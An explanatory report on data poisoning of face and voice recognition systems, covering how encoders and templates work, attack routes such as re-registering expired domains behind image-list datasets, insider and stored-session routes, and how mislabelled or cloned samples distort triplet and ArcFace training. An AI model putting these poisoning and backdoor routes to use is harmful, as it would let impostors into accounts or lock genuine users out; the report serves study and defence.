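# Data poisoning of face and voice recognition with synthetic samples

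## How face and voice recognition models learn and check identity

Face and voice recognition systems check who a person is by comparing a new image or recording with samples the person gave earlier. Phones unlock this way, and some banks confirm callers by voice. The software learns to make these comparisons by training on large collections of images and recordings. Data poisoning means adding samples to such a collection, or to the ones a user registers with, to change how the system later behaves. A poisoned sample can be an ordinary photograph under a false name. It can also be synthetic, meaning software made or altered it, as with a face swap, a generated face or a cloned voice.

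In verification, a person claims an identity, for instance by typing a username, and the system checks the claim against one stored record. In identification, the system searches a whole database for a match. Both use the same parts, all of which appear in a single login.

### From camera or microphone to decision

Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, describe a face recognition system as a chain of separate models. Suppose a customer holds up a phone to log in to a bank. A neural network called the detector finds the face in the picture and returns a box around it and the positions of five landmarks, such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth. An alignment step then rotates and scales the face so that the eyes are at fixed positions, which removes differences in pose that are unrelated to identity. Next, a spoof detector classifies the image as either a live person or a fake,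 such as a printed photo or a replayed video.

If the image passes, it goes to the encoder, the neural network that turns a face image or a voice recording into an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 in the systems that Le Roux and colleagues built). No single number has a plain meaning, but the distance between embeddings matters because training shapes the encoder to place samples of one person close together and samples of different people further apart.

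The last step needs no neural network. When the customer signed up, the system ran her first samples through the same chain and stored the result as her template. It now measures how similar the new embedding e is to the template t, often by cosine similarity:

s(e, t) = (e · t) / (‖e‖ ‖t‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and it falls as they diverge. The system accepts the attempt if the score is above a threshold the operator has set. Some systems use an equivalent test, computing a distance and accepting anything below a limit. Commercial products differ in the capture step. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* describes a phone camera that projects thousands of invisible dots to build a depth map and also takes an infrared image. The phone converts both into a representation and compares it with the enrolled one.

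A voice login works the same way, with a recording in place of a picture. In Apple's account of Siri, quoted by iMore, a first model picks out the phrase "Hey Siri" and averages the sound over the phrase's parts into a fixed-length list of numbers. A second network maps that list into a "speaker space", where recordings of the same speaker tend to lie close together. The phone then checks the new recording's distance from the enrolled recordings against a threshold. Some voice systems expect a fixed phrase, and others accept any speech. A voice spoof detector looks for signs of replay or synthesis.

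NIST, the US standards institute, sets rules for logging in to government services in its *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025). The rules allow face recognition only with a spoof detector and forbid voice comparison.

### Where data shapes the outcome

A developer trains the encoder long before any customer signs up. The developer gathers samples from many people, each labeled with the person's identity, and trains the network with a loss (a penalty for errors) that pulls samples with the same label together and pushes samples with different labels apart. After training, the developer freezes the encoder and supplies it to operators such as banks and phone makers.

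Most of the customers whose identity a model checks were never in its training data. Le Roux and colleagues call this the open-set setting and treat it as the current standard in face recognition. It limits what poisoned training data can do, because the encoder has no output for a particular customer, and a false label therefore cannot simply teach it to identify the attacker as her. Poisoned samples can change how the encoder maps faces in general, or faces of some type, which changes her embeddings along with other people's. An attacker can target her more directly if the developer happened to collect photographs of her from the web, or if an operator retrains the encoder on its customers' data.

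Enrolment is the step in which a user gives the first samples against which later attempts are compared, and nothing in the encoder changes during it. Li, Baird and Lin (2022), in *Defend Data Poisoning Attacks on Voice Authentication*, went through the registration of Amazon's Alexa, which asks for four spoken queries, and of Siri. They point out that neither product retrains its network at that moment, since the user would have to wait for the training to finish. The encoder only computes embeddings, and the system stores them or their average:

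t = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n

Siri's user profile holds five separate speaker vectors after the initial set-up, according to Apple's text as quoted in iClarified's *Apple Explains How It Trains Siri to Recognize Your Voice* (2018). A bad enrolment sample affects only one user, but it can have a large effect on that user's profile. In a system that averages four recordings, one bad recording makes up a quarter of the average, whereas a single training image may be one of millions.

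Templates also change after enrolment, because faces age and people grow beards. Pixel Envy's *Apple Releases More Information About the TrueDepth Camera and Face ID Security* quotes the conditions under which Apple's Face ID updates its data. After a successful unlock, the phone may keep the new representation for a limited number of further unlocks. After a failed match, it can add a new capture to the enrolled data if the score was close enough to a match and the user entered the passcode immediately afterwards. Anyone who resembles the owner closely enough and knows the passcode would also meet these conditions.

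Siri has a similar mechanism, which Apple's *Personalized Hey Siri* calls implicit enrolment, as opposed to explicit enrolment at set-up. Over time, the phone adds speech it identifies as the owner's to the voice profile. Apple warns, in a passage reproduced in iMore's *How 'Hey Siri' Works*, that if enough recordings of other people enter the profile early on, the device might begin to reject the owner, accept strangers, or do both. This could happen without an attacker, for example in a busy household. NIST's guidelines permit updates of this kind but require a time limit on them, and the service must erase the samples once it has adapted the template.

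A new encoder can change a template too. Embeddings from different encoders are not generally comparable, so an operator who replaces the encoder must recompute every template. Help Net Security's *How Apple's Face ID works, learns, and protects* reported Apple's statement that the iPhone X could run its stored enrolment images through an updated network, so the user would not have to enrol again. (Apple's support guide now lists only mathematical representations among the saved data and describes the images as discarded.) After such an update, a fault in the new encoder can affect people who enrolled years earlier with good samples.

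Older designs were trained on each user's samples. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (Kamel, Sood and colleagues, 2025) classes as traditional the voice systems in which developers first fitted a statistical model of speech in general, then adapted it into a separate model for each speaker at enrolment. Another older design is a classifier with one output per enrolled person, which the operator must retrain as people join and leave. In both designs, a bad sample under a customer's name is used directly to train the system's model of that customer. Much of the research on poisoning used classifiers with one output per person, as Le Roux and colleagues complain, so its success rates should not be assumed to apply to an open-set encoder without new tests.

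The spoof detector has its own training data, labelled "live" or "spoof", while the encoder's data is labelled with names. Le Roux and colleagues trained theirs on a public collection, CelebA-Spoof, their encoders on a second collection, and their face detectors on a third. An attacker who adds fakes labelled "live" to the spoof detector's training data doesn't change any embedding or template, but some fakes will then reach the encoder, whichever customer they imitate.

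### The threshold and its two errors

Two samples of the same person almost never give the same embedding, because light, pose, a cold or a cheap microphone will shift it. The scores of genuine users therefore spread out and overlap with those of other people, so two kinds of error are possible at any threshold. The false rejection rate is the share of genuine users' attempts that the system rejects, and the false acceptance rate is the share of other people's attempts that it accepts.

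In an invented example, ten attempts by the genuine user score 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.81, 0.77, 0.74, 0.71, 0.66, 0.58 and 0.47. Ten attempts by other people score 0.63, 0.55, 0.46, 0.41, 0.36, 0.31, 0.27, 0.22, 0.15 and 0.08.

| Threshold | Genuine attempts refused | False rejection rate | Other people's attempts accepted | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 4 of 10 | 40% |
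| 0.50 | 1 of 10 | 10% | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| 0.60 | 2 of 10 | 20% | 1 of 10 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 0 of 10 | 0% |

Poisoning changes the scores but not the threshold. If a damaged encoder lowered every genuine score by 0.10, the false rejection rate at a threshold of 0.60 would rise from 20% to 30%. If a tampered template raised one stranger's score from 0.41 to 0.75, the system would accept him at every threshold in the table. In a test with thousands of strangers, accepting him would barely raise the false acceptance rate.

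ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021) distinguishes two pairs of terms. The false non-match rate and the false match rate measure errors in one-to-one comparisons, while false rejection and false acceptance are defined over whole transactions, which can include several attempts. A user who fails once and gets in on the second try has had a false non-match but no false rejection. Many authors use the two pairs interchangeably, which does little harm as long as each transaction consists of one comparison.

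NIST's guidelines set the maximum false match rate at 1 in 10,000 for every demographic group and recommend a false non-match rate under 5%. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies login devices, sets similar limits at the stricter levels for biometric components in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025). At those levels, a laboratory tests 245 people, and the limits are 0.01% for false acceptance and 5% for false rejection. At the basic levels, it tests 25 people, and the limits are 1% and 7%.

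All these acceptance figures describe strangers who aren't trying to deceive the system. The ISO/IEC standard excludes deliberate attackers. The FIDO Alliance measures attacks separately, as the share of fakes of one type that the complete system accepts, and sets a limit of 15% or 7% depending on the level. A product can therefore be certified even if it accepts one honest stranger in 10,000 and 7 in 100 fakes of one type. Both figures come from tests of the finished product, and neither test covers its training data.

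### Data poisoning and its aims

NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, defines data poisoning as an attack in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying samples. Kamel and colleagues put it as a problem with two levels. The developer holds a clean collection D_c, and the attacker adds a poisoned collection D_p. The developer trains on both without knowing it and arrives at the model settings θ* that give the lowest training loss:

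θ* = argmin_θ Σ L(f_θ(x), y), summed over all samples (x, y) in D_c and D_p

Here f_θ is the model, x is a sample, y is its label and L is the loss. The attacker looks for the D_p that makes θ* best serve their purpose, subject to |D_p| ≤ ε|D_c|. They never modify the model directly, because the developer does so by training it as usual on the poisoned data. ε limits the ratio of poisoned to clean samples, whereas the poisoning rate usually means the poisoned share of all samples. Five poisoned samples for every hundred clean ones therefore give a poisoning rate of about 4.8%.

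An attacker may aim to cause general damage. NIST calls this an availability attack, and in a login system it locks many legitimate users out of their accounts. It is the easiest kind of attack to notice because overall accuracy drops.

An attack on one chosen person has little effect on the system's average accuracy. The attacker wants the system either to reject that person or to accept the attacker in their place. NIST classifies this targeted poisoning as an integrity violation. That label fits impersonation better than rejection, because a customer who cannot log in has lost access, even if the service works for everyone else.

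The remaining aim is a backdoor, a behaviour that the model learns from poisoned samples and shows only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be a pair of patterned glasses, a small patch in the corner of the image or a faint wave pattern across the whole face. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, and Le Roux and colleagues found that backdoored encoders scored about as well as clean ones on ordinary tests. The attacker must both poison the training data and present the trigger at login.

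NIST's definition of data poisoning covers only training data. Research on biometrics often also applies the term to enrolment, as Li and colleagues do when they describe an attacker who replaces some of a new user's recordings with his own. In that case the encoder can be clean and only the template corrupted, so enrolling the user again with genuine samples fixes the problem. If the encoder were poisoned, it would corrupt the new template too.

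### Synthetic samples, and deepfakes at login

Synthetic face samples come in several kinds:

- face swaps, which put one person's face on another person's head in a photo or video
- generated faces, which may belong to nobody or may show a real person in a scene that never took place
- morphs, which blend the faces of two people into one image
- genuine photographs with alterations, from a changed age or expression to pixel changes too small for a viewer to notice

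Kamel and colleagues distinguish text-to-speech, which speaks new sentences in a cloned voice, from voice conversion, which makes one speaker's recording sound like another person. An attacker can also splice synthetic words into a real recording or add faint noise calculated to mislead the model. Replaying a genuine recording is also an attack on voice systems, although it involves no synthetic audio.

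Whether a sample is synthetic is a separate question from whether it is poisoned. A developer may train on generated faces for legitimate reasons such as privacy, while the attacker in Li and colleagues' study used ordinary recordings of his own voice under someone else's name.

Showing a deepfake at login to a system that has not been tampered with is a different kind of attack. Holding a screen up to the camera or playing a cloned voice to the microphone is known in standards as a presentation attack, and feeding the fake file in digitally behind the sensor is known as an injection attack. The Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has now added criteria for detecting injection attacks, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

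In either version, a deepfake presented at login does not itself change the encoder, the template or the threshold. But if the system updates its templates from accepted logins, a successful deepfake can join the enrolled data and poison the template.

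## How synthetic samples reach the training data

A poisoned sample can change a shared model only if the developer trains on it. The developer might scrape it from the web, buy it from a supplier, receive it from a dishonest employee or retain it after a customer's identity check. On each route, what an attacker can do depends on whether they control the sample, the name attached to it, or both. An attacker who controls only the picture is limited to the names already in the collection, but one who also controls the name can file their own face under a customer's name.

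The last column of the table separates what researchers have demonstrated in tests, what people have observed outside research, and what remains assumed.

| Route | Who controls the sample | Who assigns the identity | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos and videos posted online | The person who posts them | The collector, often from a title or search term | Wrong labels observed; deliberate poisoning assumed |
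| Links that change later | Whoever now owns the web address | The original maker of the collection | Control of images demonstrated; effect on face recognition assumed |
| Bought or crowdsourced collections | The contributor or supplier | Usually the same party | Observed in other kinds of system; assumed for faces and voices |
| Insiders | The employee | The same employee | Fake employees observed; tampering with training data assumed |
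| Stored customer sessions | The applicant | The operator's own check | Deepfakes passing checks and training on sessions both observed; the combination assumed |

### Photos and videos posted online

Researchers often build face and voice collections from celebrities, because the web holds many pictures of them under known names. VGG Face contains 2.6 million images of 2,622 people, and according to *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems* (2026) it comes with a text file of image addresses for each person. *VoxCeleb* (2017) built a voice collection from the same list of people by searching YouTube for each name and downloading the top 50 videos. Software then checked that the person on screen was the one speaking and that the face matched the celebrity's, which left over 100,000 clips of 1,251 people.

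The uploader therefore controls the recording and influences its label through the title. Labels already go wrong by accident. *The VoxCeleb Speaker Recognition Challenge* (2024) examined 232 test pairs that all the winning systems of 2022 and 2023 got wrong. Of the 16 pairs that the collection listed as the same speaker, 12 were label errors: four involved different people with the same name, and eight involved siblings who appeared in videos titled with a celebrity's name. Human checkers had missed all 12. These pairs were the hardest in the test, so they don't show how common such errors are overall. Some uploaders also mislabel people as a joke. *VoxCeleb Enrichment for Age and Gender Recognition* (2021) mentions videos of the American television host Conan O'Brien under the name of Tarja Halonen, the former president of Finland, whom he resembles.

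An attacker could exploit the same weakness with a face swap. A video that puts a celebrity's face on another speaker, with the celebrity's name in the title, might pass both automatic checks and add the wrong voice to the collection. This scenario is inferred from how the software works, not from a reported attack. *Who Do I Sound Like?* (2018) also notes that VoxCeleb2, a larger successor intended mainly for training, was filtered less strictly for false matches.

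*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) simulates one person altering all the pictures of themselves that a scraper will collect and label with their name. The experiment starts with the altered pictures already in the training data, so it tests their effect but not whether a real scraper would have collected them.

### Links that change after the check

The makers of many image collections publish only a list of web addresses, with a label for each, because the images would take too much storage or raise privacy and copyright problems. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker can exploit this. The owner of an address can replace the image after the collection's maker has looked at it and before a developer downloads it, but the label stays the same.

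An attacker can replace images in a dataset that is distributed as a list of web addresses without breaking into anything. Domain names are leased, so when an owner stops paying, anyone can register the name. The attacker registers it and puts a different image at the old address, and every developer who later downloads the images on the list receives that one under the original label. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because the dataset's maker and the developer see different data.

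Three of the collections they measured consist of faces:

| Collection | Images | On expired domains | Purchasable for $1,000 | Approximate number purchasable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG Face (2015) | 2.6 million | 3.70% | at least 0.17% | 4,400 |
| FaceScrub (2014) | 100,000 | 4.51% | at least 0.61% | 610 |
| PubFig (2010) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |

The last column multiplies the purchasable share by the size of the collection. The researchers counted a domain as expired only if lookups from two data centres, in both May and August 2022, found no record of it. To find out whether anyone still downloaded these old lists, they bought six domains from each collection and logged the requests. They counted a download only when a single internet address requested at least 90% of the images on their domains, and at least half of its requests to those domains were for that collection.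 By this strict count, people downloaded VGG Face at least three times a month and FaceScrub at least seven times. The researchers answered every request with a "not found" error, so they showed that they controlled the images without poisoning any data.

FaceScrub and PubFig came with cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that change if the file changes, but almost none of the third-party download tools checked them. VGG Face did not include hashes.

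If the 4,400 images were spread evenly across VGG Face, each person would have fewer than two, against an average of about 990 genuine ones. To target one celebrity, the attacker would need expired domains that happen to hold many of that celebrity's pictures. An ordinary bank customer is not on the dataset's list of people, and the attacker cannot add names to it. The images would be better suited to planting a backdoor, because the attacker can spread its trigger over many people's images.

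Carlini and colleagues tested their attack on a model that learns from images and captions. After they replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the training data, the model misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. The success rate may be different for a face encoder, which learns from identity labels instead of captions.

Voice datasets built from YouTube are less exposed to attackers who buy expired domains. The VoxCeleb lists contain YouTube video IDs, and nobody can buy the ID of a deleted video.

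### Bought and crowdsourced collections

A developer who pays strangers to record themselves usually relies on them for both the sample and the name attached to it. A contributor could use generated faces to sign up as several people, or submit a cloned voice as their own. A supplier of a finished dataset has even more control, since the buyer may never deal with the people recorded in it.

There is little evidence on whether contributions from the public have poisoned biometric systems, but they have corrupted other systems. MITRE, a US research organisation, catalogues attacks on AI in ATLAS. An early version of its case list, copied on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, includes the poisoning of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from people's messages, and of VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files. The security company Group-IB claims in *Weaponized AI* (2026)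 that attackers have planted malicious data in public datasets that developers later used for training. The report does not name the datasets or the models, so the claim is hard to assess.

Moderators may also act too late. Carlini and colleagues studied Wikipedia, which publishes a downloadable snapshot of its English articles twice a month. Its software copies the articles in a predictable order. An attacker can therefore edit an article just before it is copied, and the false text stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer removes it from the live site minutes later. A voice collection with regular public releases would have a similar weakness if its reviewers checked new recordings only after each release.

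### Insiders

An attacker has the most control as an employee who prepares training data, because they can add a cloned recording, label it with a customer's name and mark it as checked.

Criminals sometimes get hired under false identities. Group-IB describes a campaign in which more than 300 US companies unknowingly employed remote IT workers linked to North Korea, who used stolen or invented identities. The workers wanted access and money, and Group-IB does not report that any of them changed a training set. Companies can reduce the risk by limiting access to models and data. Entrust, which checks identities for banks and other businesses, states in its *AI Transparency Notice* that only staff who need its models and data for their jobs can access them, and that human reviewers oversee the labelling. Those reviewers are also insiders and could pose the same risk.

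### Customer sessions kept for training

People who open an account remotely typically photograph an identity document and take a selfie. These pictures are valuable to the developer of a face recognition system because they involve the same kinds of phones, lighting and documents that the system will be used with.

Entrust fine-tunes its models on its own data and uses its clients' checks for machine learning unless the client opts out. The client is the business, such as a bank, not the person in the picture. A separate Entrust policy covers audio recordings and possible voiceprints from verification videos, but this doesn't show that the company trains on voices. Persona, another identity-verification company, tells users that it uses no personal data for AI training. According to Biometric Update's *UK lays out privacy policy for One Login identity verification*, the British government's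 One Login service deletes selfie biometrics after 30 days, which leaves less time to reuse them.

Spain's data protection authority fined Yoti, a British identity company, €950,000, including €200,000 for invalid consent to this kind of reuse in research and development, according to PPC Land's *Spain fines Yoti €950,000 over biometric data and consent failures*. The regulator found that the app's users consented "by default" to such use of their biometric data, according to Biometric Update's *Spain's AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations*. It did not allege that any of the data was poisoned.

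Stored sessions get their labels differently from scraped photos. If the spoof detector passes the selfie and the encoder matches it to the document photo, the operator has two pictures already classified as genuine and as the same person. Storing them with those labels takes the least effort. But a fake that passed both checks would then enter the next training set labeled as genuine, because the error that let it through also produced its label.

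Fraudsters are submitting large numbers of fakes to identity checks. Group-IB counted 8,065 attempts to get past one financial institution's checks with deepfake photos between January and August 2025, and linked them to 5,702 fraudulent accounts and 88 devices. However, it also states that 1,618 "of those attempts" took place between September and December 2024. If the total includes them, the count for January to August 2025 is 6,447. Entrust's fraud report, summarised in *Deepfakes, Social Engineering, and Injection Attacks on the Rise* (2025), links deepfakes to one in five biometric fraud attempts. Both companies sell protection against this fraud, and neither figure measures how many fakes are in training data.

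Group-IB's *Deepfake Fraud* describes an earlier case in which attackers obtained the identity documents of an Indonesian lender's customers. They changed the clothing and hairstyle in the document photos and used the results to pass both the face match and the spoof detector. Some used virtual camera software to carry out injection attacks. Group-IB found over 1,100 attempts and put the rate at about 0.05% of two million users.

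A rough calculation shows how many such fakes a training set might contain. Suppose a company keeps two million sessions, 1,000 of them (0.05%) are fakes, and its spoof detector misses 7%, the limit the FIDO Alliance sets at its stricter levels. The system would then accept 70 fakes. Entrust randomly reviews about 3% of its checks each month. A review on that scale would include about two of the 70 on average. Removing those would leave 68 in the data, or 0.0034% of all sessions. The true number could be much higher, since the 0.05% counts only fakes that somebody found.

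That is a tiny share, but each person in such a collection may have only two pictures, so one fake selfie can be half of that person's training data. The damage depends on how the attacker made the fake. The Indonesian fakes were made from the victim's own photo, so the name on them would be roughly right but the label "live" would be wrong, which mainly harms the spoof detector. A morph that also resembles the attacker would give the encoder a misleading example of the victim's face.

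The people behind these fakes want loans, so any poisoning would be a side effect. It would require an institution that both accepted the fakes and trained a model on its sessions. Group-IB does not report whether either institution trained a model this way.

### Has it happened to a deployed system?

These records contain no confirmed poisoning of a deployed face or voice recognition system. The early ATLAS list has eleven cases. Those about face recognition involve a misconfiguration at Clearview AI, a physical attack on face identification and a hijacked camera, while the poisoning cases are Tay and VirusTotal. MITRE (2023) also mentions losses of over $77 million after an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition system, but calls the attack adversarial and does not mention poisoned data. The security company Trend Micro later submitted a case to ATLAS based on what it calls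 a real-world data poisoning attack on a cloud-hosted model, but does not identify the model as part of a biometric system.

Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale training set when they wrote, and they looked for signs of one by searching for domains that had changed both owner and images. In one collection of about three million captioned images, the only such domain belonged to a reseller who used it to show advertisements. In another, of about 400 million, at least 175 million images had changed since its release, and nobody could individually check the reasons for most of these changes. The researchers examined a few thousand domains and found nothing malicious. They did not run this search on the face collections.

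The lack of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have taken place. A bank that loses money to a deepfake will usually find out, but when a poisoned model rejects a genuine customer, the error looks like any other false rejection. Companies also keep their training data private and have little reason to publicise a problem with it, and ATLAS depends partly on cases that others submit. If each attack had a probability r of being discovered and published, n independent attacks would all remain unreported with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. Nobody has measured r, but if it were 5%, for illustration, ten attacks would all go unreported about 60% of the time.

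Such attacks may also be rare because criminals have a simpler option. Group-IB found ready-made deepfake photos and videos on sale for $10 to $50. As long as these get past the checks, a criminal who wants one fraudulent account has little reason to spend months poisoning a model.

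## How bad samples change what the model learns about a person

The effect of a bad sample depends on which loss the developer trains with. Two kinds of loss are common for face and voice encoders. One compares samples with each other, and the other compares each sample with a learned centre for every person in the training set. Both rely entirely on the label to identify the person in each sample.

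### The triplet loss and four labelling cases

Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face encoder at Google on groups of three images. The loss for one group is

L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + α, 0)

Here a is the embedding of a starting image, called the anchor, p is the embedding of another image with the same label, and n is the embedding of an image with a different label. The function d is the squared distance between two embeddings, and α is the margin, which Schroff and colleagues set to 0.2. Every embedding has length 1, so d lies between 0 and 4 and equals 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity. For example, d = 0.6 means a similarity of 0.70, and d = 2.0 means a similarity of 0.

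If the image with the same label (p) is closer to the anchor (a) than the image with a different label (n) by at least the margin, the loss is zero and the triplet doesn't change the model. Otherwise, training moves a and p closer together and a and n farther apart. The distances below are invented, and the anchor is always a real photo of the victim.

| Training data | Distance to same label | Distance to other label | Loss |
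|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.6 (victim) | 2.0 (stranger) | 0 |
| Attacker's photo labelled as the victim | 2.0 (attacker) | 2.0 (stranger) | 0.2 |
| Clone of the victim labelled as someone else | 0.6 (victim) | 0.7 (clone) | 0.1 |
| Clone labelled correctly | 0.3 (clone) | 2.0 (stranger) | 0 |

With clean data, 0.6 − 2.0 + 0.2 is negative, so training changes nothing. When the attacker's photo has the victim's name, the loss is 0.2 and training pulls two different people together. The network may do this by learning to treat the two faces as similar in general, or by memorising some detail of that one photo and leaving the attacker's other photos where they were. Only the general change would help the attacker at login, and a varied set of photos makes memorising harder.

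The conflict is worse if the training set also contains photos of the attacker under his own name. If the mislabelled photo is the anchor, p is a real photo of the victim at 2.0, and n is one of the attacker's correctly labelled photos at 0.6, the loss is now 1.6. Training then pushes the attacker's two photos apart and pulls the mislabelled one towards the victim's.

A clone labelled as someone else has the opposite effect on the victim. At a distance of 0.7, the clone is slightly further from the anchor than the victim's other photo, but the gap is smaller than the margin. Training pushes the real photo away from the clone, and because the network treats similar faces similarly, this may also push the victim's real samples away from each other. Schroff and colleagues selected negatives at about this distance, which they called semi-hard, because choosing the hardest ones early on could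 make the model give every image the same embedding. This rule would therefore tend to select a convincing clone.

The same clone can also serve as the anchor. Its distance might be 2.0 to a real photo of the person named on its label and 0.7 to a photo of the victim, which gives a loss of 1.5. Training then moves the labelled person's photos towards the clone, and so towards the victim's photos in the embedding space.

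### Why a few wrong labels can matter so much

A triplet with zero loss contributes nothing to the gradient, the set of corrections that training applies to the network. As training proceeds, more and more clean triplets reach zero, while many of the mislabelled ones do not. The share of active triplets that contain a wrong label is

εw / (εw + (1 − ε)c)

where ε is the share of all triplets with a wrong label, w is the share of those that are still active, and c is the share of clean triplets that are still active. Suppose that 1% of triplets contain a wrong label and all of these stay active. While half of the clean triplets are active, the wrong ones make up 2% of the active total. When only 2% of the clean triplets are still active, that figure rises to 34%, although nobody has added any more bad data.

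In an active triplet, the pull on p is proportional to the unsquared distance between a and p. At squared distances of 2.0 for an attacker's photo and 0.6 for a genuine one, the attacker's photo is pulled nearly twice as hard.

Developers usually skip easy triplets to save time, which can increase the effect of bad samples. Schroff and colleagues warned that searching the whole training set for the hardest examples would select mostly mislabelled and poor-quality faces. Instead, they searched within batches of a few thousand images, with about 40 faces per person, and used every pair of images with the same label. One wrong photo among 40 is in 39 of the 780 possible pairs, so 2.5% of the person's photos affect 5% of the pairs.

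### ArcFace and other margin-based losses

Comparing triplets becomes awkward with millions of images because the number of possible combinations explodes. Deng, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *ArcFace*, compare each image with one centre per person instead. The loss for an image is

L = −log [ e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) / (e^(s·cos(θ_y + m)) + Σ e^(s·cos θ_j)) ], summed over all people j other than y

The image is labelled as person y. The angle between the image's embedding and the centre of y is θ_y, and the angle to the centre of another person j is θ_j. The scale s (unrelated to the similarity s above), which Deng and colleagues set to 64, makes the loss change sharply with small differences in angle. The margin m, which is 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees, makes the image count as further from its labelled centre than it is, so training has to bring it closer.

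Training adjusts the centres along with the encoder, and each centre ends up near the average direction of its person's embeddings. A wrong photo can therefore move the victim's centre as well as the photo's own embedding. The angle between an image's embedding and its labelled centre is about 90 degrees early in training and typically about 30 degrees by the end.

With these angles, the formula treats good and bad labels differently late in training. The calculation assumes 93,000 people, with unrelated faces at right angles to each other.

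| Sample | Angle to labelled centre | Nearest other centre | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labelled | 30° | 90° | less than a billionth |
| Shows nobody in the set | 90° | 90° | about 42 |
| Shows another person in the set | 90° | 30° (that person's own) | about 86 |

A mislabelled sample pulls strongly on the wrong person's centre, whether or not the person it shows is in the training set. The loss also pushes the sample away from all the other centres, and divides this push according to how well each centre matches the image. If the sample shows nobody in the set, the push is spread thinly over 93,000 centres. If it shows someone in the set, nearly all of the push is away from that person's own centre, so training damages what the model learns about two people.

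### A clone under the right name

A correctly labelled clone could affect which features the encoder learns to use, even though its loss in the triplet example was zero. If only the victim's samples include clones from a particular generator, the traces that generator leaves, such as a skin texture or a faint hum in a voice, are a reliable clue to the victim's label. The encoder might then place other output from the same generator near the victim, even when it imitates someone else.

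Clones can also narrow the range of appearances the encoder is trained on. Suppose 30 of the victim's 40 photos in a batch are clones of one picture. Of the 780 pairs, only 45 compare two real photos, while 435 compare two clones and provide very little information about how the victim looks in poor light or ten years later. With ArcFace, the victim's centre would also drift towards the cloned picture. For a voice, the equivalent would be many cloned sentences in the same flat reading tone.

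The closest test of this second concern uses near-duplicates of real photos. In *Different Defects, Different Effects*, Dias, Pinto and colleagues (2026) studied MS1MV3, a cleaned collection of 5.2 million photos of about 93,000 celebrities. They trained an ArcFace encoder on the original collection and on versions with particular defects removed. Removing near-duplicates, which made up 15.4% of the images, raised average accuracy on five tests from 97.20% to 97.27%. Removing the same number of random images from each person gave 97.18%. Repetition therefore seems to reduce overall accuracy slightly, but near-duplicates don't contain the traces that generators leave in synthetic images. The repetition was also mostly mild. The largest group held 108 near-identical images, but half of the people affected lost no more than about 12% of their photos when near-duplicates were removed.

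### What experiments on label noise found

Researchers have long studied the wrong labels that occur by accident when data is collected from the web. They distinguish label flips, where a photo of one person in the set has another person's name, from outliers, where the photo shows none of the people in the set. An attacker's samples are outliers if the attacker appears in the set only under the victim's name. A clone of the victim under someone else's name acts as a label flip if the victim is also in the set.

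An early test, *The Do's and Don'ts for CNN-based Face Verification* (2017), found that performance clearly declined as the share of wrong labels rose from zero to 2%, 5% and 10%. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *The Devil of Face Recognition is in the Noise*, then compared the two kinds of error. They paid for 50 annotators to spend a month cleaning 1.7 million photos of 59,000 celebrities, then deliberately corrupted 10%, 20% or 50% of the cleaned photos. They tested how well the trained encoder could find a person among a million distractors.

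Label flips did much more damage than outliers. A-Softmax, a margin-based loss that preceded ArcFace, beat two simpler losses on clean data but did worse than both when noise was high. That fits the account above, since a stricter loss also enforces wrong labels more strictly.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the number of clean photos fixed, at up to a million, and added one to five times as many label flips. The encoder performed much worse than with the clean photos alone. This contradicted earlier work on a task with ten kinds of object, where a model had tolerated 20 wrong labels for every correct one.

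They also cleaned part of two real collections by hand. For MS-Celeb-1M, the source of MS1MV3, an encoder trained with A-Softmax on 3.7 million uncleaned photos found the right person 70.6% of the time. Removing the bad photos left 1.76 million and raised the result to 73.5%. The cleaned subsets beat the full collections in only two of six comparisons, both on the other collection, MegaFace, which only partly supports Wang and colleagues' claim that the cleaned subsets do better.

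Newer tests measure the damage in terms closer to those of a login system. In *Sub-center ArcFace*, Deng, Guo and colleagues (2020) corrupted MS1MV3 and measured how often the encoder rejected genuine comparisons. They set the threshold to accept one stranger in 10,000, the maximum that NIST allows. The table shows their results on IJB-C, a standard test collection, with acceptance rates converted to rejection rates.

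| Corruption of the training data | Clean part alone | Plain ArcFace | Sub-center ArcFace | Sub-center, after removing suspect photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% outliers | 4.0% | 5.5% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| 50% outliers | 4.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% | 4.5% |
| 25% flips | 3.8% | 5.7% | 6.4% | 4.9% |
| 50% flips | 3.9% | 24.2% | 28.0% | 21.9% |

At 25%, flips and outliers harm plain ArcFace about equally. At 50%, flips increase rejections of genuine comparisons sixfold, while outliers less than double them. Results are worse at stricter thresholds. When the encoder may accept only one stranger in a million, training with 50% flips raises the share of genuine comparisons it rejects from about 10% to 72%.

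Small numbers of accidental errors have much weaker effects. Dias and colleagues found 1,887 cases in MS1MV3 where one person's photos were split between two or more labels, the accidental version of a clone under another name. These cases affected about 4% of all labels. Merging the split labels changed average accuracy from 97.20% to 97.23%, a difference no larger than the variation between two training runs. The encoder trained on the merged labels reached the original's best accuracy in 22% fewer steps, so the contradictory labels seem mainly to have slowed training.

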